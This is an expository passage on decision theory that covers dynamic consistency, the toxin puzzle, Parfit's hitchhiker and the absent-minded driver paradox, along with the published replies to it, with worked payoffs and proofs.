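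Machina illustrated the point with a mother who has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either. The coin favours Abigail. Her brother Benjamin objects that their mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. The mother replies that he has had his chance. If the only things that counted were the options still open, Benjamin would be right, and he would be right again after each toss he lost.

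A defender of Hammond can accept the mother's decision and describe the outcomes more fully. Receiving the treat after a fair toss is a different consequence from receiving it without one, and once the fairness is part of the outcome, she no longer violates expected utility. In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Wakker argues similarly. He considers examples in which earlier commitments seem to affect later preferences, and traces each to a confounding factor, such as an outside commitment or a choice missing from the tree. This approach answers the mother's case well, but it is harder to find such a factor in the urn case, where no one has a claim to the prize for green.

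McClennen himself proposes resolute choice. Machina's agent has later preferences that already agree with her plan, but McClennen's agent may have later preferences that, considered alone, would lead her to guess amber. She still guesses blue because she settled on that plan and nothing unforeseen has happened since. He argues that she does better than the other two by the standard all three used at the start, since she gets 2/3 without having to buy a commitment device. Strotz would reply that this standard is no longer hers when she comes to guess.

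*Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* reports an experiment that classified participants who departed from expected utility as resolute, naive or sophisticated. The results were inconsistent with Bayesian updating for more than half of all participants. Such findings describe how people choose but do not establish which of the three types is rational.

### The toxin and the desert

The dispute can arise even when people have ordinary attitudes to risk. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner detects whether she has the intention. If she does, the money reaches her account the next morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she is then free to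 change her mind.

If she would pay 10,000 dollars to avoid the illness, then intending to drink and then drinking is worth 990,000 dollars to her. Never forming the intention is worth nothing. She would do best to intend to drink and then not drink, but if she already plans to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink. And when the afternoon comes, she will have no reason to drink, since the money will already be in her account or lost.

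Kavka rules out the easy solutions. The contract forbids her to hire a hypnotist, or to arrange for her fortune to go to a political party she hates if she fails to drink. She also can't treat drinking as evidence that she has won, as she might in Newcomb's problem, because either earlier winners drank no more often than losers or there were no earlier players. He concludes that she cannot form an intention at will, any more than she can believe whatever she likes. Her intentions depend on her reasons for acting, and although the million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink, she has no reason to drink.

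Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a similar problem, which decision theorists now call Parfit's hitchhiker. A man's car breaks down at night in the desert. The only other driver in the area will take him home for a reward, which he can pay only after they arrive. He is a poor liar and never does what would be worse for him. He knows he would break a promise to pay, because paying would gain him nothing once he was home. The driver can tell that he wouldn't pay, and leaves him there.

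Suppose that rescue is worth a million dollars to him, the reward is 1,000 dollars, and the driver judges correctly with probability $q$ whether he would pay. A policy of paying has an expected value of $999{,}000q$, and a policy of refusing has $1{,}000{,}000(1-q)$, so paying is the better policy whenever $q$ is above about 50.03%. Once he is home, he has already been rescued whether or not he pays. If he considers only the effects of his act, refusing leaves him 1,000 dollars better off.

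In both problems, the agent's policy affects whether she receives a benefit that comes before she has to act, so the first agreement condition fails. The hitchhiker is the clearer case because the driver predicts what the hitchhiker will do. Kavka's scanner detects only an intention, so someone who could intend to drink and later change her mind would escape the dilemma. If she cannot, or if the scanner also detects such changes in advance, her problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's.

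The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational hitchhiker would pay. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued for "constrained maximisation", a disposition to keep mutually beneficial agreements with others who are likely to keep them too, even when breaking an agreement would be to one's advantage. People can partly read each other's dispositions, so those with this one receive offers of cooperation that others miss. Gauthier judged dispositions by whether they maximised a person's utility, and counted an act as rational if it expressed a disposition that was rational to have.

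In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he replaced this with a more limited test, under which a person should carry out a plan as long as she can expect to do better by continuing than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes the test, since paying leaves him $999,000 better off than being left in the desert. The person who drinks the toxin also passes, with a gain of $990,000.

Threats may fail Gauthier's later test. Suppose an agent can threaten a rival, and the threat will succeed with probability 0.9 and gain her 10, provided she really would carry it out. If it fails and she carries it out, she loses 20. Without a threat she gets 0. The policy of making the threat and meaning it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But once the threat has failed, carrying it out leaves her with −20, when she could have had 0 by never making it. Under Gauthier's later test she should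 not carry it out, although the policy that was best at the planning stage requires it. He had taken the opposite view in earlier work on nuclear deterrence.

The standard reply to Gauthier is that a useful disposition can lead to an irrational act. Parfit gives an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and tells the robber to go ahead. Since threats no longer work on him, the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. By the same reasoning, it is rational for the hitchhiker to become someone who pays, but still irrational for him to pay. Causal decision theorists take the same view of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

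The example shows that Gauthier cannot infer that an act is rational solely from the fact that it was rational to acquire the disposition behind it. But the man with the drug has stopped reasoning well, while the hitchhiker may reason clearly and see that a policy of paying got him home. On the standard view, someone who reasons correctly in the desert must hope that once home he will reason differently or act against his reasoning. Parfit accepted this, arguing that a theory of rationality can be right about which acts are rational even if it implies that people should acquire dispositions that are irrational by its own standards. Gauthier thought that an agent would not have to reject a correct theory to achieve her aims.

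### What follows from dynamic consistency

Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proved which further assumption this justification needs. He worked in Savage's framework, in which an act assigns an outcome to each state. Let $\succsim$ be the agent's initial ranking of acts and $\succsim_E$ her ranking after she learns that $E$, an event she thought possible, has occurred. The act $fEh$ has the outcomes of $f$ inside $E$ and those of $h$ outside it.

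Two axioms connect the rankings:

- **Dynamic consistency.** If two acts have the same outcomes outside $E$, the agent ranks them in the same way before and after learning $E$.
- **Consequentialism.** If two acts have the same outcomes inside $E$, she is indifferent between them after learning $E$.

The second axiom expresses Hammond's idea that only what is still possible should affect a choice. As Galanis describes it, preferences after an event must not depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen. Ghirardato showed that these two axioms, together with the other basic axioms of Savage's theory, imply that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule.

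The central step of a proof takes one line. For any acts $f$, $g$, $h$ and $k$,

$$fEh\succsim gEh\iff fEh\succsim_E gEh\iff fEk\succsim_E gEk\iff fEk\succsim gEk$$

The first and last steps follow from dynamic consistency, because in each pair the two acts agree outside $E$. The middle step follows from consequentialism, because replacing $h$ by $k$ changes nothing inside $E$. The shared outcomes outside $E$ therefore do not affect the original ranking, which is the sure-thing principle. In the urn, $h$ and $k$ correspond to the two prizes for green, so the agent whose guess depended on that prize has to give up one of the axioms.

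With the sure-thing principle in place, Savage's other axioms yield a prior $P$ and a utility function $U$ such that she maximises expected utility. To see that she must also update, give $f$ and $g$ the same outcomes outside $E$ and apply the two axioms once more:

$$f\succsim_E g\iff \sum_{w\in E}P(w)\,U(f(w))\;\ge\;\sum_{w\in E}P(w)\,U(g(w))$$

Dividing both sides by $P(E)$, as in the earlier proof, gives the ranking by expected utility under Bayes' rule.

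Suppose an agent maximises expected utility under her prior and keeps dynamic consistency but gives up consequentialism. She can keep her original ranking whatever she learns, so that $\succsim_E$ is the same as $\succsim$ for every event $E$. This is dynamically consistent because her ranking never changes. It violates consequentialism because, of two policies that do equally well inside $E$, she still prefers the one that would have done better outside it. Wei Dai used the theorem in 2009 to identify consequentialism as the axiom that his theory rejects.

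In ordinary problems this agent makes the same choices as one who updates, because the policies being compared differ only inside $E$ and their values outside $E$ cancel. The two agents choose differently in the case of the neighbour, whose present on days with a dry forecast depends on what the walker would do after a forecast of rain. After such a forecast, the agent who updates takes the umbrella. The agent who keeps her original ranking still compares 6 for following the forecast with 7 for never taking the umbrella, so she leaves it at home.

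The agent who updates has not violated Ghirardato's first axiom here, because it applies only to pairs of policies with the same outcomes outside $E$. These two differ outside $E$ because one of them brings a present on dry days. She can satisfy both axioms and still abandon the policy she judged best at the start. Guaranteeing that an agent never does this requires a stronger form of dynamic consistency that covers every pair of policies, and this stronger form conflicts with consequentialism in a case like the neighbour's.

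Machina and McClennen also let the agent's later choice depend on what would have happened otherwise, but they do so to allow preferences like those in the Allais and Ellsberg problems, which violate independence or the sure-thing principle from the start. An agent with such preferences has to give up consequentialism to carry out her plans, even in an ordinary tree where all three agreement conditions hold.

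| | Maximises expected utility under the prior | Carries out her best plan in the urn | Carries out her best plan in the neighbour's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates by Bayes' rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sophisticated chooser in the urn | No | No | No |
| Machina's and McClennen's agents | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps her original ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two agents who maximise expected utility assign a single probability to each colour, so their best plan for the urn may differ from the other two agents' best plan. An agent who keeps her original ranking therefore needs no special attitude to risk or to unknown probabilities. She has to defend only the weight she gives, when she acts, to outcomes in states she already knows are not actual.

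## 1997: the problem of the absent-minded driver

### Two exits that look the same

An agent who keeps her original ranking gives weight to outcomes that can no longer happen. But planning and updating can also lead to different choices when she hasn't ruled out any outcomes. Piccione and Rubinstein showed this with the example of an absent-minded driver, which involves no chance moves.

A man is sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. He has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he can't turn back and has to spend the night at a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

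Few people would lose count of two exits, so Piccione and Rubinstein suggest imagining the seventeenth exit instead. A driver might forget that he has passed the sixteenth, or he might picture every exit clearly and still be unable to tell which one he has reached. They also assume he has no outside help, such as a tally on the dashboard.

Both exits belong to one information set, so he has only two fixed policies. Always exiting gets him 0 and always driving on gets him 1, so at the bar he plans to drive on and sleep at the motel.

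Then he reaches an exit. Under his plan he passes both exits on every trip, so he assigns a probability of 1/2 to this being the first. Exiting now has an expected payoff of (0 + 4)/2 = 2, while driving on has a payoff of 1, so he wants to exit.

That conclusion is as unstable as the plan. If he is a driver who exits, he would have taken the first exit he reached, so he must be at the first exit now, where exiting is worth 0. He should therefore drive on, and the argument starts again.

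The woman with the bottle of wine abandoned her plan because her preferences changed, and the walker revised her probabilities because she heard a forecast. The driver has the same preferences at the exit as at the bar. He has learned nothing about the road either, since he knew all along that he would reach an exit.

### The best plan at the bar

The driver can do better if he randomises, because drawing afresh at each exit gives him some chance of passing the first and leaving at the second. Isbell's result leaves room for this gain, since the road passes through the same information set twice. Let $p$ be the probability that he drives on at an exit. He reaches home with probability $p(1-p)$ and the motel with probability $p^2$, so the policy is worth

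$$V(p)=p^2+4p(1-p)=4p-3p^2$$

If he tosses a coin at each exit, his expected payoff is 1.25. The best value of $p$ is 2/3, which gives him an expected payoff of 4/3. He then turns off too early on a third of his trips, gets home on two ninths, and sleeps at the motel on four ninths.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, rejected some economists' view that only this randomised version deserved attention. They argued that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, and that a driver may have nothing to randomise with. Even if the driver can randomise, the conflict remains.

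### What he wants at the exit

Suppose that he has reached an exit and gives probability $a$ to its being the first. He considers a new probability $p$ of driving on, which he would use both here and at any later exit. If this is the first exit, the whole problem still lies ahead of him and is worth $V(p)$. If it is the second, he gets 1 with probability $p$ and 4 otherwise, or $4-3p$ on average. He therefore expects

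$$a(4p-3p^2)+(1-a)(4-3p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p=\frac{7a-3}{6a}$$

as long as $a$ is at least 3/7. For smaller values of $a$ he would simply exit. The formula gives 2/3, the plan he made at the bar, only if $a=1$. He would have to be certain that he had not yet passed an exit, and Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable in someone whose plan often takes him past the first one.

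A more natural belief depends on the policy he has been following. Let $q$ be its probability of driving on. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on a fraction $q$ of them, so the second should have $q$ times the probability of the first. This makes $a=1/(1+q)$, and the formula becomes

$$p=\frac{2}{3}-\frac{q}{2}$$

Under his best plan, $q=2/3$ and $a=3/5$, so he now wants to drive on with probability 1/3. At the exit, he calculates that keeping the plan is worth 1.6 and changing it is worth 1.8. But at the bar, driving on with probability 1/3 was worth only 1.

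| Probability of driving on | Value at the bar | Probability he would switch to at an exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 4/9 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 5/12 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

If he switches from 2/3 to 1/3, his belief about where he is changes too, and he then prefers 1/2. From 1/2 he moves to 5/12, and further revisions bring him closer to 4/9, the only policy he would confirm on reaching an exit. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 96/81, or about 1.19, so a driver who insists on a policy he will still endorse on the road loses about 0.15 in expected payoff compared with the best plan.

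Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, repeat the calculation with $p$ as the probability of exiting and find that the driver prefers $p=(3-a)/(6a)$. Under the self-confirming policy, the driver's belief is $a=9/13$, so $p=5/9$, which agrees with driving on with probability 4/9.

Counting trips shows where the apparent gain of 0.2 comes from. Over 300 trips under the best plan, the driver reaches the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times. Switching to 1/3 lowers the expected payoff at the first exit from 4/3 to 1, a total loss of 100, and raises it at the second from 2 to 3, a total gain of 200. The net gain of 100, spread over 500 visits, is 0.2 per visit. But the expected payoff at the first exit already includes whatever happens at the second. Every trip begins at the first exit, so if he switched there every time, he would lose 100 over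 the 300 trips.

The driver's reason to depart from his best plan could come from either his belief about where he is or his assumption that he can reset his behaviour at both exits at once. Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a "modified multiselves" approach that drops this assumption and gives him no reason to depart from the plan.

The conflict can arise even when the best plan involves no lottery. In another of their problems, an agent chooses left or right on two occasions that she cannot tell apart. She then chooses a third time, knowing that it is the third choice but not remembering the first two. She gets 1 for going left all three times, 3 for going left, right and right, and 0 for anything else. Always going left is her best policy, and no lottery does as well. But when she faces one of the first two choices, she gives each occasion a probability of 1/2. Going right now and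 right at the end then seems worth 1.5, since it would bring her 3 on the second occasion and nothing on the first.

### Two principles of rationality

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the paradox to a conflict between two principles that are both hard to give up. Under the first, a person who has chosen an optimal plan need not check it again unless her information or preferences change, so the driver keeps his plan. Under the second, a person should always maximise her expected payoff given her current beliefs, so the driver departs from his plan. The two principles never conflict for a person with perfect recall.

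They later restated the conflict as a test. Suppose the driver has a program that uses the three payoffs to calculate the rational probability of driving on, and he runs it at every exit. Before acting on the result, he may replace the program with one that drives on with a fixed probability $p^*$ from then on. If the first program is rational, one would expect him to keep it whatever $p^*$ is. But if its answer is 2/3 and $p^*$ is 1/3, his expected payoff is again 1.6 if he keeps it and 1.8 if he replaces it, so he should replace it to maximise that payoff.

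The only probability of driving on that he would never want to replace is 4/9. (Piccione and Rubinstein give 5/9 here, but this is a slip, since elsewhere they correctly give 5/9 as the probability of exiting.) They add that it is easy to find another test that 4/9 fails. For example, if he could replace the program while still at the bar, he would exchange 4/9 for 2/3.

In their original paper they call commitment to the best initial plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. One resolution they consider is to give up the second principle when the agent's own actions affect the probabilities of the points she cannot tell apart. Savage's states of the world do not depend on what the agent does, but the driver is at the second exit only if he drove past the first. So if positions on the road count as states, his problem violates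 the first agreement condition as well as the third.

### Beliefs about where one is

The rule $a=1/(1+q)$ is an instance of a general definition of belief. Let $X$ be an information set, $h$ a point in it, and $P(h)$ the probability that the agent reaches $h$ under her policy. Her frequency-based belief in $h$ is

$$\frac{P(h)}{\sum_{h'\in X}P(h')}$$

If she faced the same problem again and again, this would be the proportion of her visits to $X$ that she made at $h$.

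Piccione and Rubinstein find a second definition reasonable too. It starts from complete paths through the tree. Each path keeps its original probability, and if it meets $X$ several times, the agent divides that probability equally among the visits. Writing $P(z)$ for the probability of path $z$ and $n(z)$ for the number of times it meets $X$, her path-based belief in $h$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{z\text{ through }h}P(z)/n(z)}{\sum_{z\text{ through }X}P(z)}$$

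Suppose the driver tosses a coin at each exit to decide whether to turn off. In 200 trips he visits the first exit 200 times and the second 100 times, so his frequency-based belief that he is at the first exit is 2/3. The path-based definition gives 3/4, because the half of his trips that end at the first exit contribute 1/2 to it, and the half that reach both exits contribute 1/4 to each. Without absentmindedness, both definitions reduce to Bayes' rule.

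To compare frequency-based and path-based beliefs, Piccione and Rubinstein use a version of the problem philosophers call Sleeping Beauty. A random event has two equally likely outcomes, say heads and tails. After heads the agent visits an information set once, and after tails she visits it twice and cannot tell the visits apart. Frequency-based beliefs assign a probability of 1/3 to each of the three visits. Path-based beliefs assign 1/2 to the visit after heads and 1/4 to each visit after tails.

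Now somebody offers her a bet at every visit. She gains $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. With path-based beliefs she expects to gain 5 cents on each bet, so she accepts every time. After heads she gains $1.10, but after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents on average. With frequency-based beliefs she expects to lose 30 cents on each bet and turns it down.

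Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump'", though they do not think it settles which definition is right. It shows that path-based beliefs are a poor guide for someone who decides at each visit whether to bet. An agent who compared whole policies before the coin landed would see that always accepting loses 45 cents on average, and would refuse the bets, whatever she later believed about her position.

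They offer another argument for frequency-based beliefs, in which the agent is also uncertain about the time. If each visit takes one unit of time, there are four combinations of coin result and time, and she gives each a probability of 1/4. At the information set, she can rule out only heads at the second time. Bayes' rule then gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. The argument depends on the four combinations starting with equal probabilities. They say this is consistent with the description of the coin, but the description does not require it.

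The driver's conflict remains under either definition. With path-based beliefs, he gives the first exit a probability of $1-q/2$. Under his best plan, that probability is 2/3, and he would want to drive on with probability 5/12. The policy he would now confirm is to toss a coin at each exit. It is worth 1.25, which is more than 1.19 but less than the 4/3 he would get by keeping his plan.

### Forgetting what one has seen

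A plan can also fail at the moment of action when no path meets an information set twice. The agent who saw a coin land, forgot the result and then had to guess it was one example. In the full version of that problem, she can stop after either result. Halpern and Pass use these payoffs:

| | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 2 |
| Play on and guess heads | 3 | −2 |
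| Play on and guess tails | −6 | 4 |

Her best plan is to stop after heads, play on after tails, and guess tails, which is worth (2 + 4)/2 = 3. But when she sees heads, she would rather play on and guess heads. The reverse plan, playing on only after heads and guessing heads, is worth 2.5, and she would want to abandon it when she saw tails. The driver had one policy that he would confirm, but this agent has none, because the continuations she prefers after heads and after tails require different guesses, and she can't tell the results apart when she guesses.

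If she switched plans only after heads, she would be guessing heads in one case and tails in the other, which no policy allows. Halpern and Pass cite Halpern's 1997 observation that if an agent always knows which policy she is following and can change it, the information sets no longer describe what she knows. She could tell from her policy how the coin had landed.

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, doubts that she could make the switch. When she has to guess, she will have no sign that she departed from her plan, so she will assume that she followed it, conclude that the coin landed tails, and guess tails. If she plays on after heads, she will get −6 instead of the 2 she could have had by stopping. Battigalli argues that if she has some means of changing what she will later believe, the decision tree should include it, which makes it a different problem.

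Piccione and Rubinstein reply that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer in the field might be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still be able to tell them whether to fire. Similarly, a person may forget the details of a long report but still remember what she decided to do after reading it.

Such people exist, but the reply does not show that planning and updating conflict. An agent who can remember a decision can account for this in her original plan. She would play on after either result, remember which guess to make, and have an expected payoff of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. She would not want to change that plan after seeing the coin.

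### How much memory a plan needs

An agent can forget some things without upsetting her plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that planning-optimal and time-consistent policies coincide under a condition that rules out absentmindedness and allows the agent to forget her own choices, but not what she knew about chance moves. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, calls this kind of memory occurrence memory.

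To see why the condition is enough, suppose that at some information set the agent finds a better way to continue than her plan. No path passes through this set twice, and her expected payoff at the start is the sum of the contributions from paths that pass through it and paths that don't. The better continuation raises the first contribution without changing the second. If her plan could have included this continuation, the plan was not optimal.

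The decision maker may be unable to write the improvement into her plan if she can reach some later information set both through the present one and by another route, because the improved plan might need a different action on each route. This happens in the coin problem. Under Piccione and Rubinstein's condition, however, a chance move cannot have separated the two routes, so one of her own choices must have. By Isbell's result, she needs to consider only fixed policies, which take a single branch at each of her own choices. She therefore travels at most one of the two routes, and her plan can specify the action that suits it.

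Conversely, a policy that is best from each information set where she makes her first decision onwards is best overall, because her choices don't affect the probabilities of those sets.

The condition can fail even if the agent never learns anything about chance moves that she could forget. Suppose she comes to a red door and a blue door, and a coin toss she doesn't see decides the order. At each door she can stop or go through, and at the second she doesn't remember the first. She gets 3 for stopping at the first door, 0 for stopping at the second, and 2 for going through both. Her best policy is to stop at either colour, which always gets her 3. But suppose she plans to go through both. When she reaches the red door, she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. She would get 1.5 on average by stopping there, and 1 by going through and changing only her plan for the blue door.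 Both are less than the 2 she gets from her original plan, so she keeps it. Piccione and Rubinstein use a decision tree of this shape to show that a policy can be time consistent without being optimal.

Kline's *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002) identified how much an agent can forget before planning-optimal and time-consistent policies can differ. His condition, A-loss recall, lets the agent forget her own choices, but lets her forget an observation only if she has also forgotten a choice of her own that led to the difference in what she observed. For any tree that violates the condition, some payoffs make the two kinds of policy differ.

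The coin problem satisfies A-loss recall if the agent places the coin herself instead of tossing it. She still forgets which side is up before she has to guess, but under any fixed policy the same side is always up, so one guess is enough. She places the coin tails up, keeps playing, guesses tails and gets 4, and she never wants to do anything else along the way.

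## 1997: replies to the driver problem

*Games and Economic Behavior* published the absent-minded driver problem in 1997 together with a group of replies. Four of them, starting from different assumptions, concluded that the driver should follow the plan he made at the bar, which is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit. In a closing response, Piccione and Rubinstein sorted the replies by whether the driver has a planning stage before he sets out and whether, when he is at an exit, he can control what he will do at a later one.

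In their own calculation, the answer to both was yes. The driver planned at the bar, then reconsidered at an exit as though he could change his behaviour both there and further down the road. The only policy he would then confirm was to drive on with probability 4/9.

### One exit at a time

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in a paper also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997). They thought the example "provocative and worth having" but denied that it contained a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and he knows that he will reason the same way at the other.

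When the driver considers a change, he treats his choice at the other exit as fixed. But the two choices must be the same, so he looks for a probability that he would have no reason to change if he expected to use it at the other exit too. Such a policy is called action-optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same test in their original paper as the "modified multiselves" approach, since it adapts Strotz's idea of one person as several selves.

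Suppose the driver expects to drive on with probability $q$ at the other exit. As before, he is $q$ times as likely to be at the second exit as at the first.

| | At the first exit | At the second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $1/(1+q)$ | $q/(1+q)$ |
| Payoff if he exits now | 0 | 4 |
| Expected payoff if he drives on now | $4-3q$ | 1 |

The $4-3q$ in the table is what he can expect once he reaches the second exit. The gain from driving on now, compared with exiting now, is therefore

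$$\frac{(4-3q)+q-4q}{1+q}=\frac{4-6q}{1+q}$$

If $q$ is below 2/3, the gain is positive and he would rather drive on for certain, while if $q$ is above 2/3 he would rather exit for certain. He has no reason to change only when $q=2/3$, because both actions are then worth 1.6. He also chose $q=2/3$ at the bar.

A driver who cannot randomise has no action-optimal policy, even though always driving on is his best plan. If he always drives on, he would rather exit, as before, and if he always exits, he could get home by driving on just once.

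Arbital raises the question of how the driver gets from this calculation to an action, even when he can randomise. At $q=2/3$ every action is equally good, so at the exit he has no reason to draw with probability 2/3 rather than simply turn off. He can only say that his plan was to draw and that he would gain nothing by departing from it.

### Why the best plan passes

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every planning-optimal randomised policy is also action-optimal. The driver's payoff formula shows why this holds in his case. At the bar, the policy $q$ is worth $V(q)=4q-3q^2$, which has slope $4-6q$. The gain from driving on once is this slope divided by $1+q$, the average number of exits he reaches per trip. The slope is zero where $V(q)$ is highest, so he gains nothing by deviating from the optimal policy.

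The same argument works for any decision tree with information sets of the usual kind. Suppose an agent shifts a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from action $a$ to action $a'$ at an information set $X$. She now does $a'$ instead of $a$ on a few of her visits. The chance that this happens twice on one path is of order $\varepsilon^2$, which is small enough to ignore. The value of her policy therefore changes by about

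$$\varepsilon\sum_{h\in X}P(h)\,\big[W(h,a')-W(h,a)\big]$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of reaching point $h$, and $W(h,a)$ is the expected payoff of doing $a$ at $h$ and following the policy everywhere else. Dividing by the sum of the $P(h)$ turns these probabilities into her frequency-based beliefs. The expression is then positive exactly when $a'$ looks better to her than $a$ at $X$. If it did, the small shift would improve her policy, so the policy was not planning-optimal.

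This proof needs frequency-based beliefs. With path-based beliefs, a driver who follows his best plan assigns a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit. Driving on now seems worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so he would abandon the plan. Wanting planning and action to agree in this way is therefore a reason to prefer frequency-based beliefs, and it does not depend on bets.

It also matters that each point in the tree belongs to exactly one information set, though memory need not work that way. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who would recognise the first exit but who, at the second, cannot tell which exit he has reached. *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* (Board 2003) studies such variants and constructs one in which a planning-optimal policy is not action-optimal.

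### Worse plans pass too

An action-optimal policy need not be the best one. In the earlier example of the agent who goes left or right twice and forgets her first choice, going left both times is action-optimal, but another plan is better.

The driver can have the same trouble if the payoffs are different. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0 and the motel is worth 2. A policy of driving on with probability $q$ is now worth $(1-q)+2q^2$, and the gain from driving on once is $(4q-1)/(1+q)$. Three policies are action-optimal:

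| Probability of driving on | Value at the bar | Why he would not change it at an exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | If he drove on, he would take the second exit and get 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | Both actions are worth 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | Exiting would be worth only 0.5 |

The middle policy is the worst of all the driver's policies, including every lottery. It passes the test because a curve's slope is zero at its minimum as well as its maximum. The 2009 post *The Absent-Minded Driver* makes the general point that planning-optimality and action-optimality share first-order conditions but have different sufficient conditions.

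Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that several policies can be action-optimal, and have the driver choose among them at the planning stage. Piccione and Rubinstein quote their explanation that, because the driver is absent-minded, "coordination can take place only before he starts out". He can choose one policy for both exits while he is at the bar, but at an exit he cannot send a message to himself at the other one or remember having received one. On this view, his calculation at the exit only confirms that he has no reason to depart from the policy he has already chosen.

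This removes the conflict from the original problem, but it makes the driver's choice depend heavily on the plan he started with. Suppose a driver with the new payoffs set out intending always to exit, and reconsiders at an exit. He can calculate there, as he could at the bar, that always driving on is worth 2 and always exiting is worth 1. But if he can change only his present action, he will exit.

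### Two drivers instead of one

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) argues that the mistake is in the decision tree. He holds that no path should pass through the same information set twice, and that modelling decisions properly avoids the paradox. His version has no planning stage. Two agents act on the driver's behalf, each equally likely to be called first, and neither knows whether the other has already acted. Each takes the other's behaviour as given.

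If both agents drive on, the payoff is 1. If both exit, it is 0. If only one exits, the payoff depends on who was called first. The agent who exits is equally likely to be at the first exit, for a payoff of 0, or the second, for a payoff of 4, so the average is 2.

| | The other drives on | The other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1 | 2 |
| Exit | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the other agent drives on with probability $q$. Driving on is then worth $2-q$ and exiting is worth $2q$, so an agent is willing to randomise only if $q=2/3$. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each drives on with probability 2/3. This equilibrium is worth 4/3, the same as the driver's best plan.

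But the game has other equilibria in which one agent always exits and the other always drives on. Neither gains by changing, and their expected payoff is 2, which is more than any policy can give the original driver. Gilboa's agents do not know which exit they are at, but each can follow his own rule. The absent-minded driver would need two rules and a way to tell which one to use, and he lacks that information.

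Piccione and Rubinstein treat this as a sign that the two-agent game is a different problem. They also doubt that anyone driving home would think of himself as two people, equally likely to be called first, each unable to influence what the other does. They add that Gilboa's language of agents rules out by definition the driver controlling a later choice. Gilboa's model therefore cannot settle the dispute if the dispute is about whether the driver has that control.

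The two-agent game is, however, easier to test experimentally, because nobody has to forget anything. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested Gilboa's model in *Absent-Minded Drivers in the Lab* (2002). Such an experiment can show how two people coordinate when neither knows who moves first, but not whether one forgetful person ought to think of himself as two.

### A driver and a policeman

The differences between these tests matter more once an opponent tries to predict the driver. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) describes a driver who is fleeing a policeman and cannot tell the two exits apart. The policeman waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond both. A camera at the second exit catches her if she turns off there. If she escapes, she gets 1 and the policeman gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

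Let $p$ be the probability that she drives on at an exit, and $r$ the probability that the policeman waits at the first one. She escapes with probability

$$p^2r+(1-p)(1-r)$$

The driver must avoid the second exit, so she wants either to leave at the first or to pass both. If she randomises, she will sometimes pass the first exit and turn off at the second, where the camera is. One of her two fixed policies is therefore always better than randomising. But if she uses a fixed policy, the policeman can wait where he will catch her, and she would then want to change it. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in randomised policies.

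Lambert and colleagues require that no player can gain by changing a single action on a single occasion, instead of requiring that each player's whole policy be a best reply. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in this sense, whether or not the players forget things. When all players have perfect recall, these equilibria are the familiar ones. The proof follows Gilboa in assigning each player's successive choices to separate agents.

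In one such equilibrium of the chase, the driver goes on with probability 0.62 at each exit and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.45. She escapes 38% of the time. If she always took the first exit against this policeman, she would escape 55% of the time. Her equilibrium policy is the worst reply she has, and it passes the equilibrium test for the same reason as the middle policy in the earlier table. The theorem can guarantee an equilibrium partly because this test is so lenient.

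Lambert and colleagues say that their equilibria are reasonable only to the extent that one accepts the underlying assumption that a player controls only her present action. They find this assumption natural for an organisation whose members cannot coordinate, but less natural when a player has some control over her later actions.

### Intermediate degrees of control

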